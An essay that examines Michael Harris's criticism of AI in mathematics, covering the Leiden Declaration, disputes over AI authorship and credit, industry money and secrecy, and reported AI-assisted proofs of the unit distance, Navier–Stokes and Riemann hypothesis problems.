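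This is a good point about definitions, but it doesn't answer Mac. People can usually tell a valid argument from a merely persuasive one without a perfect theory of the difference. Harris relied on that difference himself when he panicked over Theorem 2.5.6. If a proof were only a matter of consensus, he could have waited to see whose side his colleagues took.

Anne Baanen was more sympathetic, and summarized the essay as saying that formalism is one ideology among others and that mathematicians may someday replace it. Harris called this summary "absolutely right". But Baanen pointed out that formalism is not the same as formalization. Harris admitted that his title blurs the two, "perhaps abusively", and said he couldn't think of one as snappy. He also conceded that nobody on the forum was arguing that mathematicians must formalize their work.

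Baanen also asked how the dispute differed from the one a century earlier between David Hilbert, who wanted to secure mathematics by formal methods, and L. E. J. Brouwer, who thought it was a creation of the mind. Harris answered that central figures in mathematics had taken part in the earlier dispute because they believed there was a crisis, whereas formalization was now a marginal concern. His answer was reasonable in 2022 but is much less convincing now. By July 2026 Gowers had formalized a complicated paper with an AI system called Aristotle, without needing to know any Lean.

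### Mathematics as "not rational"

Harris wrote about emotion in mathematics in a 2023 post, "Mathematics is not rational". He quoted the mathematician Marston Morse, who wrote that the creative scientist lives in "the wildness of logic", where reason is a servant and not the master. The August 2026 sequel, "Mathematics is not rational, really!", is about politics. Harris argues that people who endorse a statement of values are making a political decision, in Aristotle's broad sense of a decision about the common good, rather than deducing it from self-evident axioms by strict rules. He thinks the same is true of deciding who counts as an author.

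He supports this with the history of particle physics, as told by the historian Peter Galison. In 1988 the team building a detector at Stanford decided to list every physicist in the collaboration as an author of its physics papers, and to include the engineers on the first one. In 1994 a team at Fermilab, near Chicago, required authors to contribute twelve hours of work a week. Neither team could have found its rule by analyzing the concept of an author.

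Harris is right that such rules are choices, but it is odd for him to make formal derivation the measure of rationality in general after spending years denying that it is the measure of mathematical reasoning. By that standard, his own reasoning about Theorem 2.5.6 was irrational. He needs only the more modest point that people who agree on all the facts can want different things from a rule about authorship, though they can still give each other reasons.

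### The Leiden Declaration

Harris had in mind the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of values that he helped write. It grew out of a workshop in September 2025 at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, where mathematicians met historians, philosophers and AI researchers. Harris announced the drafting project in Silicon Reckoner that October. The drafters, whose attitudes to AI varied widely, took longer than they expected and published the text on 2 June 2026.

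They list five values and match each with a threat:

- Proofs give certainty and understanding, but AI can produce plausible arguments that are wrong.
- Results have specific authors who take credit and responsibility, but models often fail to cite the human work they draw on.
- Anyone should be able to check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment, but institutions may start rewarding the use of AI for its own sake, which puts researchers without access at a disadvantage.
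- Mathematicians evaluate work by shared standards, but companies announce results in press releases and blog posts before anyone can apply them.
- Mathematicians direct their own research, but problems may get attention because machines can handle them.

The recommendations are for individuals, institutions, governments and industry. According to the Lorentz Center, the drafters accept AI as a valuable tool but want mathematicians to disclose its use and to remain responsible for the correctness, originality and interpretation of their work. They also want publishers to let authors keep their articles out of training data, and mathematicians to keep publishing in peer-reviewed venues. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) wrote that he took part to counter a distorted image of mathematics, a subject whose primary goal is to expand human understanding.

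The Declaration had 2,616 signatories by 19 June and more than 3,300 by August. The International Mathematical Union and a *Nature* editorial endorsed it, as Leiden University's *Leiden is gaining a reputation for hosting meetings on integrity in science* (2026) reports. Tao endorsed it in his public lecture at the Philadelphia congress. By Harris's count at the end of July, no signatory listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon as an affiliation, though several came from the mathematics startup Axiom. He deduces that the tech industry is hostile to the Declaration, but employees of those companies may have had other reasons not to sign.

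### Who can be an author?

Under the heading "Affirm the humanity of authorship", the Leiden Declaration says that credit and responsibility belong to human beings and "should not be given to automated systems". Gowers attended the Leiden workshop and is glad the Declaration exists, but this clause is one reason he had not signed it. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he asks readers to imagine an AI that reads the literature, solves problems it finds there and formalizes its solutions, so that nobody seriously doubts them. A human would then have nothing to take credit or responsibility for. He also supposes that a language model can explain the solutions as well as anyone could wish, and asks whether mathematicians should resist such a future, and why.

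One answer is that it would take much of the fun out of mathematics. Gowers would be sad about that, but he doesn't think society should do mathematics the hard way just because a tiny fraction of the population enjoys it. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, has a similar worry. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he says recent statements on AI often conflate mathematicians' fears for their jobs with the aim of research.

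Gowers is much more worried that mathematical culture could die. If people stop spending years becoming experts, the literature could grow enormously while nobody understands it. To prevent this, he would change what mathematicians reward. He thinks that if one person gets an AI to solve an important problem and another works out how to explain the solution, the explainer should get most of the credit.

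Harris reports that Gowers and Hales both regard an AI as the author of the unit distance counterexample, which an OpenAI model found. Hales told him so in conversation. Gowers is more cautious in his post, where he writes that nobody has credited the solution to a human and nobody should, but does not ask mathematicians to credit the machine. He expects the whole system of owning theorems to break down, and compares theorems to stars, most of which have no names.

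Harris would give authorship only to something that intends to be an author. If a pile of blocks fell over and spelled out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he says, the blocks would not be its author. He also wonders why an AI that did have intentions would want to be a mathematician rather than a ballet dancer. On responsibility, he notes that nobody suggested blaming the tank for the gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal during the decades that courts spent assigning blame.

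The blocks support Gowers's view as much as Harris's. They show that a proof can exist without an author, which is roughly what Gowers says about the unit distance problem, but not that the credit belongs to a human. The case for human responsibility is stronger than the case for human credit. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that AI agents cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible, and that the scientists who use them must oversee them, disclose what they did and answer for the results.

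In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results on open problems. The company's staff took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs but said that their system had generated the arguments and that claiming human authorship would misrepresent their origin. In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, Harris suggests that the company's professed respect for the Declaration may be insincere. One of his readers replied that people can respect a position and still disagree with it.

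Harris has a better argument, based on the authorship rules of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computer science research. The association requires every author to be an identifiable human being who has made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the work. Harris concludes that OpenAI will have to name human authors to publish in the association's journals. It could not sign as a company, because the association does not permit collective authorship. But if OpenAI's account is accurate, it isn't obvious that any of its employees contributed enough to qualify, so the proof might have no eligible author.

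The drafters ask authors to disclose their use of AI, and whether they do so is easier to check. In September 2026, De Bie checked a week of new papers in two fields for statements about AI, partly so that he could politely remind authors of their duty to report their methods (*On AI statements in mathematics papers*, 2026).

But disclosure doesn't protect the people whose earlier work the machines use. Bachman points out in *The Leiden Declaration* that mathematicians cite the results they rely on directly but not usually the results behind those. As machine proofs accumulate, human contributions will sink further down the chain of citations, and he sees nothing in the recommendations to prevent this.

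### Refusing formalization

At the Philadelphia congress, Harris told Hales that he was thinking of stipulating in his future articles that nobody may formalize them. He knew he couldn't enforce this, but he wanted to show that people can still make decisions about the future of mathematics, and to register his opinion that formalizing research is almost always a waste of time. By Harris's account, Hales called this irresponsible because the example it set could lead to bridges collapsing and airplanes crashing. Hales later explained that he hadn't meant bridges and airplanes literally, and mentioned software bugs that had caused, or could have caused, catastrophes.

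Harris replied that he found the danger exceedingly remote, though he understood why engineers need to verify software. He thought it much more likely that formalized mathematics would serve autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Neither man gives much of an argument for his forecast. Hales would have to explain how leaving a number theory paper unformalized makes an aircraft's software less safe, and Harris how formalizing it helps anyone build a weapon.

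A more immediate problem is that the stipulation would forbid one way to verify Harris's arguments, although he helped to write a declaration that describes mathematical arguments as open to independent verification. The stipulation is also hard to reconcile with his view of proof as an open-ended dialogue, since a reader who responded to one of his proofs by formalizing it would be going against his wishes.

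## The tech industry's money, publicity and results in mathematics

Harris says formalization bores him, but he has always been interested in who pays for it. His essay on the Central Dogma was partly about the cryptocurrency billionaire Charles Hoskinson's $20 million gift for a center for formal mathematics at Carnegie Mellon, directed by Avigad.

Daily Nous' *$20 Million Donation for Philosopher-Led Center for Formal Mathematics at CMU* quotes the university's modest announcement, which described programs that would help people find and check proofs. Hoskinson had larger hopes, predicting at the opening that "a completely new language of mathematics will evolve", that more and more journals would follow the new "paradigm", and that peer review itself would change. He also saw commercial uses, because he regards checking software as essentially the same problem as checking a proof.

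Harris interprets the gift using a distinction from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. The internal goods of a practice are what its members value for its own sake, which for Harris means understanding. External goods are what the practice needs from outside, such as money, jobs and prestige. No practice survives without them, but Harris thinks a sudden influx can push mathematics toward a paradigm that it would not have reached by following its own values. In *Replies to my fan mail* he refused to apologize for insinuating that Hoskinson was aiming at a "hostile takeover" of part of mathematics.

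This could happen without anybody behaving badly. A graduate student who sees jobs in formal mathematics has a reason to learn Lean, whatever she thinks of formalism. But the takeover has been slow. In June 2026 Harris was still describing compulsory formalization as a proposal. The reason he gave for it, unrelated to Hoskinson, was that referees could not keep up with plausible papers written by language models.

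### Secrecy and paid work

Harris admits that universities have always depended on donors, but he thinks mathematicians have mostly kept their freedom. He expects the tech industry to be different because of its secrecy. He once thought he would happily do one project with a deep learning system. Then he learned, indirectly, that a colleague agreed with his criticism of DeepMind's work with mathematicians but could not say so publicly because of a non-disclosure agreement with a prominent Silicon Valley company. After that, Harris ruled out any dealings with Google or its neighbors.

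A secondhand account from one unnamed colleague is not much evidence. But people who sign such agreements can't easily talk about them, so the shortage of public cases doesn't prove much either.

By 2026 Harris had better examples. In the First Proof project, 11 mathematicians set out to test AI more objectively on research questions, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026). They posted ten questions from their own work and encrypted the answers. OpenAI and DeepMind both claimed to have solved most of them. Harris reports that First Proof criticized both companies for a lack of transparency, and DeepMind in particular for "undisclosed human guidance", which broke the rules. He has the same doubt about Aletheia, a DeepMind system that proved a theorem in algebraic geometry in March. Twenty-eight people, about a quarter of them mathematicians, signed the article introducing it, and he wonders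 how much of its "autonomy" came from them.

He makes these points in his June 2026 Boston Review essay, "Knowledge Collapse". The essay begins with two Belgian mathematicians receiving prizes. Stefaan Vaes told the queen that mathematicians do mathematics because they like it, and Pierre Deligne said he chose research when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing". Harris calls this unalienated labor, in Marx's sense of work that still belongs to the person who does it.

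That January, a company called Handshake AI had emailed Harris's department, offering senior researchers $185 to $400 an hour, for about ten hours a week, to help train a model to read, interpret and summarize scientific papers. Harris calls the offer a textbook case of alienated labor. The results would belong to the firm that commissioned the work, and he presumes the experts would never learn its name. He compares them to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, some of whom have earned less than $2 an hour. He says the experts would earn a hundred or two hundred times more but have the same relation to the finished product.

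The comparison leaves out that a salaried professor can delete the email. Mathematicians also referee papers without pay, often for commercial publishers. Handshake's offer seems new in its purpose, since refereeing a paper doesn't usually help to build a replacement for the referee. In an earlier post, *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, Harris warned that the Silicon Valley business model would probably absorb mathematicians unless they came up with an alternative. He quoted Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar of that model, as saying that its goal is now "to automate us".

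Harris contrasts all this with mathematics as a "gift economy". He writes in "Knowledge Collapse" that proofs and definitions have to be freely available or "they don't count as mathematics". This breaks his promise in "zeroth day" never to declare that something is not mathematics, and it makes his claim true by definition. Banks and intelligence agencies have paid for secret mathematics for decades. Harris knows this, since after Edward Snowden's disclosures he tried to organize a debate in a professional journal about mathematicians' relations with the National Security Agency. The claim is more accurate as a description of how academic mathematicians treat one another.

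### Publicity and inevitability

Harris thinks that companies pursue mathematics largely for attention. His example in "Knowledge Collapse" is the Riemann hypothesis, which implies that the prime numbers are, in a certain sense, scattered as randomly as possible. Internet encryption relies on primes, so some people claim that a proof would have practical uses. Harris is unconvinced, because computers have already confirmed the hypothesis far more accurately than any physical theory behind today's technology has been confirmed, which is good enough for business. He concludes that a proof is a trophy that attracts investment by bringing prestige.

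He also objects to press coverage that presents mathematics as the next step in an "inevitable march" to artificial general intelligence, which makes decisions by a few companies look unavoidable. Some mathematicians also talk about AI as if it were inevitable. In *More thoughts on benchmarks*, written at a conference in Colorado in the summer of 2025, Harris describes asking colleagues why they had been working with the industry. One called AI a "bulldozer" and thought it better to sit on top of it than to stand in its path. Harris calls this attitude "progressive defeatism", the belief that nothing can stop what is coming, so decent people should accept it and save what they can.

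Harris's May 2025 post "Quanta disappoints yet again" had a less defeatist subtitle, "But you can complain!" The following February, however, he called one of the magazine's articles on AI "unusually informative". His complaint about inevitability also fits some coverage poorly. When OpenAI solved a famous problem about fluids in September 2026, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credited mathematicians directing a group of AI agents and, below the headline, mentioned the controversy over the result.

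"Knowledge Collapse" also criticizes an argument that Harris says is circulating among mathematicians. People said AI could never solve Go, and it did; Go is a game; mathematics is also a game; so AI will "solve" mathematics. Harris translates this into logical symbols to show that it's invalid, since its premises don't imply that what is true of one game is true of all games. The conclusion could still be true, though, and it looked much more plausible by November than it had in June.

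### Whose benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems used to measure and compare AI systems. Several of the colleagues Harris met in Colorado had helped design benchmarks to the industry's specifications. The problems usually need known answers that a computer can check quickly. SciLogs' *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* explains that hard questions with clean, simple answers have become difficult to find because the models improve so fast.

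Harris wanted benchmarks that might interest mathematicians for their own sake. He published two questions in April 2025 and the full list on 26 July. He set a deadline in 2026 and promised to replace any question that someone solved before then. He also said he had been thinking about a few of the problems himself. Unlike industry benchmarks, which test whether a system can reach an answer its examiners already have, Harris's list tests whether it can find out something that a working mathematician wants to know.

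Others soon moved in the same direction. First Proof took its questions from its authors' research, though they already knew the answers. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open problems, sorted by significance according to mathematicians' opinions. Epoch also wants the collection to supply a "denominator", so that people can compare the number of problems AI solves with the number it tries. None of this guarantees understanding, since a system could solve an open problem with a proof that nobody can read.

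### Mathematics on a laptop

In *No Unicorns*, from February 2026, Harris wanted to show that mathematicians can use AI without going through Silicon Valley. A "unicorn" is the investors' term for a startup worth more than a billion dollars. He first made a long comparison with the plague and listed signs that a friend is turning into a "zombie", such as using the word "benchmark" for their own thinking.

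His main example is a paper by Thomas Lanard and Alberto Mínguez on Aubert–Zelevinsky duality. This duality pairs up representations of certain groups, but its abstract definition doesn't directly show which representations are paired. Lanard and Mínguez wanted an explicit recipe in terms of Langlands parameters, the labels that classify the representations. They built a database of examples and used it to train a neural network, which learns to predict an answer from cases where the answer is known. The patterns it picked up helped them form conjectures and find an algorithm. Mínguez told Harris that the project ran on a laptop. Once the database existed, the network took fewer than 100 lines of code.

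The 100 lines don't include the work on the database, or PyTorch, the free software library that supplied the machine learning. PyTorch came out of Facebook, so even this project owed something to the industry. But Harris's point was that Lanard and Mínguez didn't need a contract or a data center.

He says such projects are increasingly common. The mathematician Seewoo Lee keeps a list of "awesome papers" that use AI for mathematical discoveries. After checking part of the list, which then had 100 papers, Harris estimated that fewer than half involved the industry. One of his readers, who works at a science magazine, said the public rarely hears of such projects because people now assume that anything called AI is a chatbot.

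The approach suits problems where a computer can produce many worked examples and a person can spot the pattern behind them. Mathematicians have long used small computers this way. In the early 1960s Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer based one of the most influential conjectures in number theory on calculations by a Cambridge machine with 5 kilobytes of memory. Harris calls this computing's most consequential contribution to mathematics. The conjecture is still unproved, and neither that machine nor Mínguez's laptop was used to look for proofs.

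Harris claimed more than his examples could support. He ended *No Unicorns* by saying that the planned trillion dollars of infrastructure was likely to leave research mathematics "indifferent". Earlier in the post, he discussed an interview in which Epoch AI asked Daniel Litt, a mathematician at Toronto, why mathematicians weren't all rushing to the big labs for their computing power. Litt said the models weren't good enough yet, and elsewhere in the interview he named algebraic geometry and number theory as weak areas. Harris suggested replies that reject the question, including one based on Dean and Naibo's argument that no amount of computing would help with the problems some mathematicians care about. Harris's forecast had no time limit, whereas Litt was describing the models of the time, so better models could make his answer outdated without making it wrong.

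### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős conjectured that for any fixed ε > 0, however small, any n points in the plane have fewer than n^(1+ε) pairs exactly one unit apart once n is large enough. In remarks published by the company, Alon, Bloom and colleagues give a simplified version of the model's proof, which shows that for some fixed ε > 0 there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs.

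Harris responded within days in *About that Erdős problem*. He complained, without disputing the mathematics, that nine prominent mathematicians had commented for OpenAI and almost entirely ignored the politics of AI, in a week when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and students were booing a former head of Google at a commencement. He gave his own view by quoting an environmental policy analyst who says the question is who owns, controls and profits from AI.

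It seems a little unfair to blame people for discussing a proof when they were asked about it. Harris did give some of them credit. Melanie Matchett Wood had warned that the announcement did not show how often AI had produced supposed proofs that were wrong. Victor Wang had asked whether mathematicians who post their papers freely online want AI companies to use that work to get headline results.

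A few weeks later, Harris wrote in "Knowledge Collapse" that the result was arguably less interesting than Aletheia's theorem and owed its fame to Erdős's name, which worked like a brand. Other mathematicians valued it more highly. According to *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, Gowers called it a milestone, and Litt said it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the problem as simple to explain but mathematically deep. Erdős's name surely helped the result get newspaper coverage, but it doesn't explain Litt's excitement.

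### Navier–Stokes and the question of credit

The September result was much bigger. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Such a flow can break down, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof some 88 hours after the effort began. Another model then spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean and checking it. Nobody could have done this on a laptop, and it is hard to see how research mathematicians could stay indifferent to it.

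OpenAI says that it wants to empower scientists and that it released the proof to inform the world about the pace of AI progress, including that of its own models. It does not intend to claim the million-dollar prize. It says it started work after hearing rumors that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. This is fairly close to Harris's account of mathematics as a trophy, though a company can want both to gain publicity and to help scientists.

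The rumors turned out to concern Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Harris had cited Buckmaster in *No Unicorns* for work on fluids that used only resources his university had. Buckmaster was already an awkward example, because he had also collaborated with DeepMind under a formal agreement. By the summer of 2026 he and Alpöge were relying heavily on commercial models, and Buckmaster was paying a large OpenAI bill from his research funds. In August they showed that a related set of fluid equations, the Euler equations with an external force, can also break down.

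Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions and got no answer, but he stressed that he was not accusing anyone. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that the company denied all allegations. OpenAI recognizes the pair's priority on the forced Euler equations and says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair released it. The company thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but says it "cannot rule out" the possibility.

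Harris's claim about secrecy holds here whoever is right, because only OpenAI can examine its model's training data. Wang's question from May had also become more pressing, since it now applied to unpublished drafts as well as published papers.

Mathematicians who welcome AI have similar worries. Tao looks forward to "big mathematics", in which large collaborations leave the creative parts to people and most of the technical grunt work to machines (IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Willison 2026). But five days before OpenAI's announcement, he used Navier–Stokes to show how an AI solution could damage a field. In his scenario, summarized in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), a company solves the problem through an enormous private search and adds almost nothing to mathematics. OpenAI did better, publishing a written proof and describing how its agents worked, but the model was not available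 to the public, so nobody outside the company could repeat the search.

In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss what to do. Harvard CMSA's *Proofs and Prompts* (2026) lists a working group on open-source tools and another on collaboration with AI labs. Harris had said mathematicians still had roughly this choice, although he would probably not have joined the second group.

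### The Riemann hypothesis

In "Knowledge Collapse" Harris wrote that when mathematicians imagine becoming obsolete, the "point of no return" is often an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Many picture a nightmare in which a million-line proof marks the defeat of human understanding. Five months later, on 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is probably more than people have ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

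The proof came without a readable version. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce one, but it grew to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Harris's essay quotes the mathematician Yuri Manin, who said that a good proof is one "that makes us wiser". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but Harris had said they wanted a proof in order to learn why.

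The nightmare didn't come true in every respect, because a person was involved throughout. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where he thought two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. So the proof contains ideas that people can describe, and somebody may be able to extract an explanation from it. Harris says the goal of mathematics is to turn rigorous proofs into heuristics, and on that view most of the work on the Riemann hypothesis is still to come.

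The timing doesn't quite fit Harris's theory of publicity either. He had noticed that OpenAI's public relations became shriller than usual ahead of its planned share offering. But Anthropic went public the day before Alpöge's announcement, so news of the proof came too late to raise the price of the shares the company sold.

Alpöge also made the proof free to download, as the gift economy requires, so volunteers could check it within a day. Claude, however, is a commercial product. Harris's essay quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, looking forward to a future in which people buy intelligence "on a meter", like electricity or water. A mathematician who wants to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true has to read 17 million lines, and will probably need to pay for a model to help.
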